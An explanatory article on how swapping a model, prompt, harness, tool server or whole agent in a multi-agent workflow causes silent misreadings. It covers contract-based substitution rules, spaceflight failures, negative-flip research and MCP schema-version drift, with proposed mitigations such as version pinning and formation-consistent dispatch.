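# How replacing one agent in a workflow causes misread inputs and outputs, and how to prevent it

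## Agent workflows and the parts that get replaced

An agent workflow is a task that several AI agents carry out in steps, with each agent passing its result to the next. Companies build these workflows to answer customers, process documents and write software. The agents rarely stay the same for long, because a supplier retires a model, an engineer rewrites a prompt, or the company buys one of the agents from somebody else. The remaining agents may then accept the new agent's messages but misread them. Because the messages look normal, the workflow can finish without reporting an error and still produce the wrong result.

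### Agents, harnesses and handoffs

Each agent is built around a large language model, which takes text in and produces text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a model becomes an agent through a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that runs this loop is the harness. It turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query, and turns the outcome back into input for the model. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are well-known harnesses. Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" for the software that adds memory and particular tools, but "harness" can cover both for most purposes.

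Many tools run on a tool server, a separate program that an agent calls to look something up or change something outside itself. Agents and tool servers often communicate through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A related standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents delegate tasks to one another.

A handoff passes work, information or responsibility from one agent to another. The sender is upstream and the receiver downstream. Some handoffs are free text, while others follow a schema, a machine-checkable description of a message's fields and their types. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose triage agent sends the next agent a claim number, a policy number, an incident date, an amount and a list of documents, rather than a paragraph.

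A schema covers the form of a message, while an interface contract also states what a component requires, what it guarantees and what its messages mean. A precondition is what must be true before the component runs, and a postcondition is what the component must make true by the time it finishes. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with an operating system. Before a program can read from a file, its reference to that file must be valid; afterwards, the system must report how many bytes it read. Lin, Pao and colleagues add that agents are hard to specify this way, because the same operation can give different results in different contexts, and whether a result is safe often depends on what it means.

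### A refund workflow

In this hypothetical example, an online shop settles refund claims with three agents. A reader agent extracts the order number, delivery date, amount and fault from the customer's message. An assessor agent compares these facts with the shop's refund policy and decides whether to pay, and how much. A payer agent then issues the refund through a payment company's tool server.

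The handoffs depend on assumptions that aren't recorded in any field. If the reader leaves the delivery date empty, the assessor takes this to mean that the customer didn't give one, and asks for it. If the assessor writes "approved", the payer takes this to mean that it can send the money without any further steps. In a contract, the payer's precondition would be that the decision is final, and its postcondition would be that the customer has received the approved sum exactly once. The shop may never have written down either condition, because the three agents worked together in practice and nobody needed to.

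Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found none that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They did find narrow systems built in stages, where a routing agent hands a query to a specialist. These systems usually pass on the whole original context, sometimes with a schema, and Reid and colleagues see little room for miscommunication in them. That is reassuring about a workflow as first built, but less so after an agent is replaced, because the payer cannot learn what a new assessor means by "approved" from a full copy of the customer's letter.

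### Four kinds of replacement

The least visible change is to the model inside an agent. Suppose the shop upgrades only the reader's model. The old model left the delivery date empty when the customer did not mention it. The new one works out a likely date from the order and fills it in. The assessor receives a valid date, treats it as the one the customer gave, and never asks about it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, explains that this can happen with no change to the prompt because a prompt works as a "behavioural specification", which a different model may interpret differently. For example, a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or resolve an ambiguous phrase another way.

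Someone can also keep the model and change the prompt or the harness. Suppose an engineer at the shop rewrites the assessor's prompt so that "approved" now means the claim satisfies the policy, assuming that a member of staff will check large sums afterwards. In the payer's prompt, the word still means an order to pay. A new harness can cause a similar problem if it shortens long messages and cuts off the assessor's last line, "pay once the item is back in the warehouse".

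Replacing a tool server changes what happens outside the workflow. The shop's payer has always requested full refunds by leaving out the amount. The payment company's new server accepts the same call but refunds the price without delivery costs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a real case from GitHub, the code-hosting service. Two successive releases of GitHub's MCP server accept the same call, but one creates a public code repository and the other creates a private one.

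Finally, the shop can replace a whole agent. Suppose it buys an assessor from another supplier, which also returns a score between 0 and 1. The old score was the likelihood that the claim was genuine, but the new one is the likelihood of fraud. If the payer pays whenever the score is above 0.8, it now pays the claims that the new assessor scores as most likely to be fraudulent.

Lin and colleagues cut the subject up in another way. They describe what they call interface drift, and list four sources of it:

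- a model upgrade may change the output that the same prompt produces;
- an outside tool may change its interface description or response format without warning;
- protocols such as MCP and A2A are themselves changing quickly;
- skill packs, which are reusable bundles of abilities for agents, may behave differently across projects or model versions.

The list leaves out the agent from another supplier, but it includes two changes that a list of replaceable parts would miss. A protocol can change while every component stays in place, and a skill pack can drift without anyone editing it because the model that uses it has changed. Lin and colleagues contrast this with older computing, where the x86 instruction set has stayed backward compatible since 1978 and the basic file operations of the POSIX standard have barely changed since 1988. Their paper is a survey and reports no experiments, so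 the list describes where drift can come from but not how often it occurs.

### Why parts change so often

A company that uses hosted models often cannot leave its workflow unchanged, even if it is content with it. Providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, according to *AI Assurance*, and sometimes update a hosted model without an explicit changelog. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits on hosted models, reports that Anthropic promises 60 days' notice of a model's retirement in its documentation, but that its terms of service allow it to terminate on 30 days' notice. It also notes that providers disclose retirements in changelogs or on web pages, not in the model's responses. The messages a downstream agent receives therefore contain no notice of the change.

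Outages force replacements at shorter notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* records that the Claude Fable line of models was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Any workflow that depended on it had to switch to another model or stop. Many teams prepare for outages with a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first does not answer. Switching to a fallback is also a replacement, and it takes effect when nobody has planned any tests.

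Cost is another reason to change the model behind an agent. Lin and colleagues describe systems that route each subtask to the cheapest model likely to do it well, and report that Claude Code uses a larger model for planning and a smaller one for execution within the same loop. With this kind of routing, the model behind an agent can change from one claim to the next. In the refund workflow, a short complaint might go to a small model and a long one to a large model, and the assessor would receive both models' outputs in the same format.

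Buying agents from outside is also becoming easier. Reid and colleagues describe a market of suppliers that offer ready-made agents, often with engineers who fit them to the customer's systems, so a company can acquire an agent without the expertise to build one. The supplier's later changes to the agent then also affect the buyer.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey with interviews and case studies, found that 59% of deployed agents coordinate several models and 41% use only one. Some use several because upgrades are risky. Prompts, harnesses and tests "lock onto specific model behaviors", and a newer model can break the workflow around it, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. This explanation comes from interviews, and the paper doesn't report how common the practice is. Still, running two models where one should do costs more, and teams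 would be unlikely to accept the expense if upgrades usually went smoothly.

### Crashes and misreadings

Replacing an agent can go wrong in two ways. The easier one to deal with is a crash, because the workflow stops and an engineer finds out why. Lin and colleagues imagine an agent whose prompt asks for JSON, a common format for structured data. An upgrade slightly changes the model's output, and the program that parses it fails repeatedly.

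In a misreading, the receiver acts on a meaning that the sender did not intend, and both sides carry on working. Reid and colleagues call such a handoff between organisations a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation of the same information. The shop that bought the new assessor would see claims arriving, scores within the permitted range and payments going out. It would discover the reversed score from its accounts, or from honest customers who had waited too long for their money.

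Both kinds appear in reports from real projects. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 open-source projects. Issues are the problem reports and requests that users and developers file on GitHub. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents working together, and manual review cut these to 944. The researchers sorted the remaining reports by the problem described and, where they could find it in the discussion, by cause. They extracted 540 causes, from 57.2% of the reports.

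| Category in the study | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Integration issue | interaction and compatibility between different components | 6.7% of reports |
| Communication issue | message exchange and information flow between agents | 2.6% of reports |
| Compatibility issue | version mismatches and incompatibilities between components or frameworks | 1.4% of reports |
| Integration problem | components, agents or settings that do not fit together | 10.4% of causes |
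| Communication problem | failures to pass, route or interpret messages, or to keep shared context | 6.9% of causes |

Integration and communication thus account for a larger share of the causes than of the reported problems, possibly because a bad fit between components often appears as a different problem, such as a task that never finishes or a plainly wrong answer. Orchestration and execution was the largest category of reported problems, at 22.0%, and its most frequent type was trouble with coordination and handoffs, with 62 reports.

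The individual reports are more informative than the totals. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, a manager agent sent a structured dictionary where the schema required a string, and validation failed. In AutoGen, another such framework, a group chat that worked with version 0.2.10 of a software package crashed after an ordinary upgrade to version 0.2.13. A failure in Google's ADK-Python framework was closer to a misreading, because the software labelled agents' responses as user input and other agents misinterpreted the context as a result. In PraisonAI, context did not pass from an agent's memory to its tools, so the tools used built-in defaults and the agents kept working on the wrong web domain, example.com. A default that looked less odd might have gone unnoticed.

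The categories behind these percentages overlap, and Rehman and colleagues use the AutoGen upgrade as an example under both implementation and integration. They also did not count replacements, so we can't tell from the figures how often a swap caused the trouble. For misreadings, the more important limitation is that an issue tracker contains only problems that somebody noticed and reported. Crashes are bound to be over-represented, and 2.6% is not an estimate of how often agents misread one another's outputs.

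### What "unvetted" means

Security agencies already warn about unvetted components, but mostly for reasons other than poor fit. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that unvetted third-party components may bring excessive privileges into a workflow. It tells organisations to verify that such components come from trusted sources and are up to date. It also says that tightly coupled agent systems are more likely to fail through "subtle or previously unnoticed incompatibilities", and recommends evaluating systems under changes of tools and models.

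For the purpose of preventing misreadings, a component is unvetted until someone has checked it against what its neighbours rely on. The shop's new assessor may come from a reputable supplier, hold only the permissions it needs and judge claims better than the old one did, but it is still unvetted until someone has compared what its score means with the payer's rule for paying claims. Keeping components up to date does not help, because the newest version is usually the one that has been used least with its neighbours.

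## When a replacement is compatible with its neighbours

The shop can safely install a new assessor if the assessor can handle every claim the reader sends and its decisions still mean what the payer takes them to mean. Software engineers had a precise version of this test long before anyone built AI agents. It comes partly from design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer promoted, in which programmers write down each component's precondition and postcondition. It also comes from *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994), which works out when a program can use one type of object in place of another and still behave correctly.

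### The substitution rule

Suppose the old component has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the new one has P′ and Q′. The replacement is safe when both of these conditions hold, where ⇒ means "implies":

- **P ⇒ P′.** Any input that satisfies the old precondition also satisfies the new one.
- **(P and Q′) ⇒ Q.** On those inputs, any result that meets the new postcondition also meets the old one.

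The new component must accept every input the old one accepted, and its output must still provide everything the old one's did. It may also accept more kinds of input or give better results, since neither change removes anything a neighbour relied on.

Liskov and Wing's own version is stricter about results. It requires Q′ ⇒ Q, so the new postcondition must imply the old one without assuming P. It also forbids the new component from raising kinds of error that the old one did not, because the calling program would not be set up to handle them.

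A replacement can use the same data types as the original and still be incompatible with its neighbours. Liskov and Wing show this with a stack, which returns the newest stored item first, and a queue, which returns the oldest first. Both can have "put" and "get" operations with identical types, so a type checker would accept either one, but a program written for a stack is unlikely to work with a queue.

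Suppose the shop in the refund workflow sells only in pounds. The old assessor accepts orders in pounds (P) and returns a refund in pounds, no larger than the price (Q). The new assessor accepts orders in any currency (P′) and returns a refund in the currency of the order, again no larger than the price (Q′). Every order that was acceptable before is still acceptable, so P ⇒ P′ holds. Q′ and P together guarantee a refund in pounds, though Q′ alone does not, so the output condition holds too. The shop can make the swap, although Liskov and Wing's stricter version would rule it out. Their caution is reasonable because, if the shop later starts selling in euros, P will no longer hold, and the payer may send 50 pounds for a refund the assessor set at 50 euros.

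In the earlier example, "approved" used to mean that the payer should pay the claim, but now means that the claim satisfies the policy. Suppose the new assessor also puts "yes" in a "needs review" field when a person should look at the claim before payment. The input condition holds because the new assessor can take all the same claims as input. The output condition fails because "approved" no longer guarantees that payment can go ahead. The payer's prompt does not mention the review field, so the payer pays even when the field contains "yes".

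### Two losses in spaceflight

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The unit that measured its orientation and movement ran software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to that software's conversion of one number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which rose much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, so it went over the limit.

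Engineers had looked for this kind of problem and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three alone, partly to save computing time. They believed those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of this number on Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. In terms of the rule, P covers the speeds Ariane 5 would produce, P′ covers the speeds the software could handle, and P ⇒ P′ was false. Here engineers put an old part into new surroundings, but the comparison is the same for a new part in an old workflow. The calculation wasn't needed after lift-off. It kept running because of an Ariane 4 requirement for restarting an interrupted countdown, a feature that engineers had used once, in 1989.

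The unit detected the overflow and shut down, as its specification required. Its backup, which ran the same software, had already stopped for the same reason. The failed unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the on-board computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. An agent workflow can fail in a similar way if one agent reports an error in a text field and the next agent treats the report as an answer.

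In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blamed the crash on the way the project had reused the software. The 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code, and they thought a precondition there would probably have prevented the crash. "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly", they wrote. Ken Garlington, who took the article as a case for Meyer's method and programming language, criticised it on Usenet, and Jézéquel replied that its aims had been much less ambitious. A written precondition would have helped only if somebody had compared it with Ariane 5's speeds. The engineers could have checked this on the ground by feeding simulated flight signals into the real unit, but their full-flight simulations used a software stand-in. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

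The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost on 23 September 1999 because a program on the ground wrote its output in the wrong units. During the nine-month journey, the spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. After each firing, the program wrote the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) to a file that navigators used to estimate the spacecraft's path. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

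Here Q was an impulse in newton-seconds and Q′ was one in pound-force seconds, so the output condition failed. Unlike in the Ariane case, engineers had written the condition down, in an interface specification that set the file's format and units. The navigators could not use the file for the first four months of the flight because of format errors and faulty orientation data. They began using it in April 1999, after engineers had corrected those errors but not the units. Within about a week they noticed that something was wrong, but they relied on email instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

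The error was also hard to see from Earth. Tracking could only measure motion directly towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, so small errors added up. The navigators had aimed to pass Mars at an altitude of 226 km on the first approach. Later calculations put the actual altitude at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not survive below 80 km.

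A contract can prevent a misreading only if someone checks the actual output against it. The spacecraft's own software had done the thruster calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch, apparently because they assumed the orbiter was much like an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. NASA's investigators thought an early comparison of those results with the tracking data might have uncovered the error. They also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

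### Why agents strain the rule

For both spacecraft, an engineer could have stated the missing condition in one line, as a range or a unit. The agents in the refund workflow rely on many conditions that are harder to state. The payer needs to know whether an amount includes delivery costs. The assessor depends on how the reader marks doubt, which could be with an empty field, a question mark or the word "probably". When the payer reports "done", the staff may assume the customer has the money, although "done" could mean only that the payment company accepted the request.

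The agents must also agree on which text is an instruction. Suppose a customer writes "please send the refund to my new card". The old reader would record this as a request for somebody to check, but a new reader might pass it on as an order. The shop can't test whether P ⇒ P′ if it has never written down P. Contracts written for agents are meant to fill this gap, but they still leave the difficulty that an agent's behaviour is statistical.

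A single input on which Q fails breaks the classical rule. No reader agent gets the delivery date right on every claim, so the old reader did not satisfy a postcondition such as "the date is correct" either. A realistic postcondition has to be a rate, but accuracy, the obvious choice, can be misleading.

In a hypothetical example, the old reader makes an error in 10% of claims but flags 80% of its errors as doubtful, and the assessor sends flagged claims to a member of staff. The new reader makes an error in only 6% of claims but flags none of its errors.

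| Per 1,000 claims | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 100 | 60 |
| Errors flagged | 80 | 0 |
| Errors passed on without a flag | 20 | 60 |

Replacing the old reader with the new one raises accuracy from 90% to 94% but triples unflagged errors, from 2% of claims to 6%. The rate of unflagged errors is e × (1 − f), where e is the error rate and f is the share of errors flagged. To match the old reader's rate, the new one would have to flag two-thirds of its errors or, if it flags none, make errors in no more than 2% of claims.

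The new reader could still be the better choice, because someone has to deal with flagged errors too. Leaving aside correct claims that the old reader flags by mistake, the old reader is better only if a silent error is more than twice as bad as a flagged one. That is likely if a flagged error takes a few minutes of someone's time and a silent one sends money to the wrong person. But the shop can't make this comparison if it knows only how accurate the two readers are.

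### Backward compatibility and negative flips

Machine-learning researchers studied a similar problem before language-model agents existed, starting with people who rely on a model's advice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces the model, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

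An update is fully compatible if the new model is right on every input that the old model got right. This output condition must hold for each input separately, and few updates meet it. Partial compatibility can be measured with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

In an experiment to measure the effect, online workers played a game in which an AI adviser judged whether objects were defective. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also choose a perfect but slower method that earned nothing, so they made money only by learning where the adviser went wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams of worker and adviser did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did,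 they did worse than teams that had kept the less accurate adviser.

The workers in that experiment saw the result of each decision, and their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern of errors. A downstream agent with a fixed prompt and no feedback can't recover this way.

Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. In one test, they trained one model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, and a second on 5,000. The second was better overall, but it kept only 40% of the first model's correct predictions. Penalising new errors during training improved compatibility and, up to a point, reduced performance only slightly.

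In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied the same effect in image classification and introduced the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model classifies correctly and the new model gets wrong. They trained two copies of the same network from different random starting points. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right on about half of those images, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on about 5% of all images without improving overall accuracy. Even upgrading from the early AlexNet network to the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of images.

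To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. In a test with two models of the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged. They warned that negative flips could "wreak havoc with downstream processing", but their experiments measured only the classifier, not anything that used its output.

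### Language-model work of 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers classifiers that must learn additional categories, which reduces the margin by which they score the right answer above the others on the old ones. Preserving those margins during training reduces negative flips, but may leave the new categories less well learned. Methods like this are of little use to a company that rents a hosted model, because it can't retrain the model and has to find the flips some other way.

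The main experiments in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covered five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open-weight models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new model still failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old model had solved.

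The new wrong answers can look normal. In one arithmetic problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The older Qwen model gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. The newer one gave $2,925, which is what you get by counting only one weekday. A downstream agent would receive a plausible sum of money in either case.

Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how far its outputs had moved from the old model's. None worked for every task and update. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranking questions by low confidence put a flipped question above an unflipped one 59% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. The figure was 82% to 85% among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but a company using the models wouldn't know which questions those were.

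They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but loses some answers that only the new model gets right. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. All the models in the five updates have 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran without an explicit reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the much stronger models behind current agents. The experiments don't cover changes of prompt or harness, which Sheng and Lu suggest for future work.

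*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a swap inside a workflow. Irankhah and Arif replaced a retriever, the program that finds passages for a language model to read. The old retriever, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. They compared it with three neural retrievers on three collections of questions, at five settings for the number of passages returned. In all 45 combinations, the new retriever found a relevant passage for more questions than BM25 did, but failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. When only the top passage counted, the new retrievers failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded.

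These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, who divided negative flips by all test cases. Irankhah and Arif divided them by the old component's successes, which gives a higher figure for the same number of flips.

They then kept a language model fixed downstream and gave it the passages from each retriever. There were 424 cases in which BM25 had found relevant evidence and its replacement had not. In 345 of them the model had already answered wrongly with BM25's passages, so the swap lost no correct answers. In the other 79 the model had answered correctly with BM25's passages, and after the swap it got 76 wrong. Irankhah and Arif caution that this was a limited check with one model and one collection of questions. It also counted "unknown" as a wrong answer, so we can't tell how many of the 76 were silent failures and how many were "unknown" responses that signalled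 missing evidence.

Keeping part of the old component's output reduced the losses. On one collection, combining the old and new rankings cut the number of broken questions from 97 to 23, but the net gain in questions with a relevant passage also fell, from 1,177 to 873. On another collection, some combinations improved both figures, so greater compatibility does not always reduce performance.

A low rate of negative flips doesn't guarantee a safe replacement, because it doesn't measure how a component flags doubt. Suppose the new reader in the constructed example is right on all 900 claims that the old one got right, and on 40 more. It has no negative flips and a perfect compatibility score, but it passes on 60 unflagged errors per 1,000 claims, up from 20 with the old reader.

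*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) considers doubt and negative flips together, though for the opposite change. Its method lets an existing model decline a question, and uses held-out images to limit how many correct answers are lost as a result. The change could make a workflow safer, but it also gives neighbouring agents a response they have never had to handle. Under Liskov and Wing's rule against new kinds of error, the updated model would not be a safe replacement until downstream agents could recognise a refusal to answer.

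## When the same valid message changes meaning

A tool call can pass every format check and still do something nobody asked for if the server that runs it is a different version from the one described to the model. Under MCP, the host (the program that connects a model to its tools) fetches a list of tools from the server. The model reads each tool's name, description and input schema, then replies with a tool name and arguments, which stay fixed from then on.

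The host may send the call late because a person has to approve it first, or may have to resend it because the connection dropped. The server can change in the meantime. The call includes the tool's name but not the version of the description the model was given, so whichever version of the tool is running when the call arrives will carry it out.

### A repository that should have been private

Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server treat the same `create_repository` call differently. The tool needs only a name for the new repository, but a call may also set a `private` field to true or false. If the call leaves this field out, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private.

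GitHub changed the default because automated workflows could otherwise expose source code, configuration and commit history by accident, as the change's contributor, SamMorrowDrums (2026), explained in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*. GitHub (2026) released version 1.4.0 with the change on 17 June, two days after accepting it. The field's description now states the default, so a model that has read it can reasonably omit the field when the user wants a private repository.

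Suppose the call then reaches a server running 1.3.0, perhaps because engineers rolled back the newer version after a problem. The repository will be public. Kim and Kang confirmed this in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* by running the call on unmodified copies of both versions, with a recorder in place of GitHub's live service. They call the failure schema-epoch drift. An epoch is a tool's description together with the software and settings behind it. Drift occurs when a call written in one epoch runs in another, where the same text has a different effect on security. The substitution rule's input condition holds because 1.3.0 accepts the call, but its output condition fails.

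Two versions of Microsoft's Azure MCP Server differ in a similar way. Version 2.0.0-beta.31 always requests public network access. The next version, beta.32, made this an option that is off by default. Kim and Kang tried 30 resource names on both versions. Each time, the same call requested a resource with public access enabled on beta.31 and disabled on beta.32.

In other cases, the description doesn't change. The MCP project's reference server for Git, the version-control program, had a flaw that let one of its arguments act as a command option and create a file. The corrected version rejects the same argument. The relevant descriptions in the two versions are identical, so a host that compared them would not detect the change. DBHub, which connects agents to databases, had a read-only mode that allowed some changes to the data until a later version blocked them.

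A call can change meaning even when the software stays the same, if its surroundings change. Kim and Kang had a model ask OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, for a list of tasks in an empty session. The connection was then re-established to a different session, and in all three trials the call returned a task from that session. The call had no field for specifying whose tasks to list.

### How a call reaches the wrong version

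To test whether a commercial product would let this happen, Kim and Kang ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with a tool they had built. According to the tool's description, a call with no recipient would go to a safe destination, and the model made a call with no arguments. While the call was waiting for permission, the researchers switched the server to a version with a different default destination. The server sent the standard notice that its tools had changed, but Codex left the pending call unchanged.

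The researchers tried four update patterns, and all 12 held calls went to the new destination, so the notice of a change did not protect calls that were already waiting. Six control calls, for which the server either stayed the same or changed compatibly, went where the model had intended. Two more stopped under stricter settings. Because the tool was artificial and the researchers chose the timing, the 12 out of 12 result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

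A call can also go wrong without waiting for approval, because companies often upgrade a service gradually and run old and new copies side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each GitHub version behind a program that distributed calls at random. Whenever a call written for the new version reached an old copy, it requested a public repository. The problem went away when they kept each session on the same copy, or when the call stated `private: true`, which both versions treat the same way.

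Stating a field explicitly is an easy precaution. In the refund workflow, the payer could write the full sum, including delivery costs, instead of leaving the amount empty and relying on the payment company's default. But this works only if every version acts on the field. Azure's beta.31 has no code for the network option, so turning public access off in a call doesn't guarantee a closed resource.

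It also works only for fields someone has thought of. In another test, Kim and Kang prompted the model to fill in the risky fields. It did, but 9 of the 16 completed calls still ran on a different release from the one the model had read about. Rereading the description didn't help either, because in eight trials it never made the host fetch a fresh list of tools.

### Recording which versions may run a call

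Kim and Kang propose a remedy that they call formation-consistent dispatch. It works as follows:

1. The host stores each tool's description with a signed record of the exact software and settings behind it. The model doesn't see this record.
2. When the model makes a call, the host attaches the record to it. The host may also name one successor version, if a check finds that this particular call would have only permitted effects there.
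3. A gateway between the host and the servers sends the call to the original version if it is still available. The successor can take over only once the original has been retired and has no unfinished calls.
4. A final check, just before the call takes effect, confirms that the right version is about to run it.

If neither version can run the call, the call stops and the model has to make a new one. Nobody can add a version to a call already waiting, so if an engineer later approves another successor, the approval applies only to calls made after that.

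The check in step 2 depends on this relation, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

A program predicts the call's effects from the successor's source code, using a profile that someone has written and reviewed for that tool, and checks that they are all permitted. For example, if the user has approved a private repository and the call gives only a name, the program predicts that version 1.3.0 would create a public repository and rules that version out. It allows the same version for a call that sets `private: true`. But the program can't check that the profile covers everything the tool might do, so it has to rely on the reviewer for that.

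Kim and Kang compared policies on six calls that a user had approved under version 1.4.0. They then retired that version, leaving only 1.3.0. Three of the calls set `private: true` and three left the field out.

| Policy | Completed with `private: true` | Completed without the field | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pinning to 1.4.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
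| Blanket approval of 1.3.0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

These were two distinct calls repeated three times. The researchers chose them because one was safe on 1.3.0 and the other was not. The comparison confirms that the method can tell them apart. How much work the method would save a company depends on how many of its waiting calls are safe.

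The method needs a trustworthy host and gateway that every call passes through. The operator must also list everything that could change what a call does, including settings and outside services. That would be difficult for the refund shop, which can't see inside the payment company's systems. The tools also need profiles. Kim and Kang wrote four, which handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes. A person had to review the other three, all DBHub releases, because the developers had moved the relevant code.

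The prototype also uses a private extension to MCP that both ends of the connection must support. On one machine, it added less than a millisecond per call. With the gateway and its records spread over several machines, it added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. When 32 calls ran at once, the system handled 62.7% as many calls per second as it did without the protection. If the registry of versions is unavailable, no calls go through.

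### What version pinning leaves open

Most companies would start with version pinning, which at least stops a server from being upgraded unless someone decides to upgrade it. But *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 1,063 published coding agent setups with MCP configuration and found that 24.5% named at least one package without fixing its version. Two people who install one of these setups a week apart could therefore get different software.

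The software changes often enough for this to matter. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but something else, such as the server's description or network address, changed. Most of the affected servers had rewritten descriptions, and some of those edits may have been trivial. But 4.2% of all the servers had moved to a different host. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a new default like GitHub's wouldn't appear in these figures. Kraishan advises users to pin the host and a digital fingerprint of the package, and to have their software report any deviation.

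Another approach is to pin the tool's definition and ask the user to approve it again when it changes. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, counted how many approvals different rules would require over 604 releases of 39 servers:

| When the user must approve again | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the schema or description | 2,004 |
| Any change to the schema | 1,197 |
| The new schema allows something the old one didn't | 645 |
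| The new schema rejects calls that used to be valid | 617 |

The last rule requires the fewest approvals but misses changes that matter. For example, an update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added a field for choosing the shell, the program that interprets commands. Old calls were still valid, but a safety rule written for one shell no longer determined what a command could do in another. The third rule in the table, which Ameur and colleagues propose, would catch this update while requiring only 28 more approvals than the last rule. They surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that required approval again when a schema widened, though they couldn't determine this for two of them.

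Only one of the 580 changes that kept old calls valid altered a default stated in the schema. Changes like GitHub's may therefore be rare, but the count excludes defaults that servers apply without stating them. Checking only definitions also cannot detect behaviour that changes while its definition stays the same, as in the Git and DBHub cases.

Pinning the software itself doesn't always prevent that. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers, with all versions pinned. Over eleven weeks, seven tools changed their responses, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. A pinned package may still load newer versions of other packages or rely on a remote service that has changed. The new responses may not have meant anything different to an agent, but pinning alone couldn't guarantee that. Chen and colleagues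 suggest comparing a tool's responses with a trusted earlier record, though this can reveal a change only if one of the test requests triggers it.

Pinning an old version also keeps its security flaws. A company that had pinned the old DBHub would have kept a read-only mode that could change its data. The company would have to upgrade eventually, and any calls still waiting then would have the same problem as the six in Kim and Kang's comparison.

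### One word, two meanings

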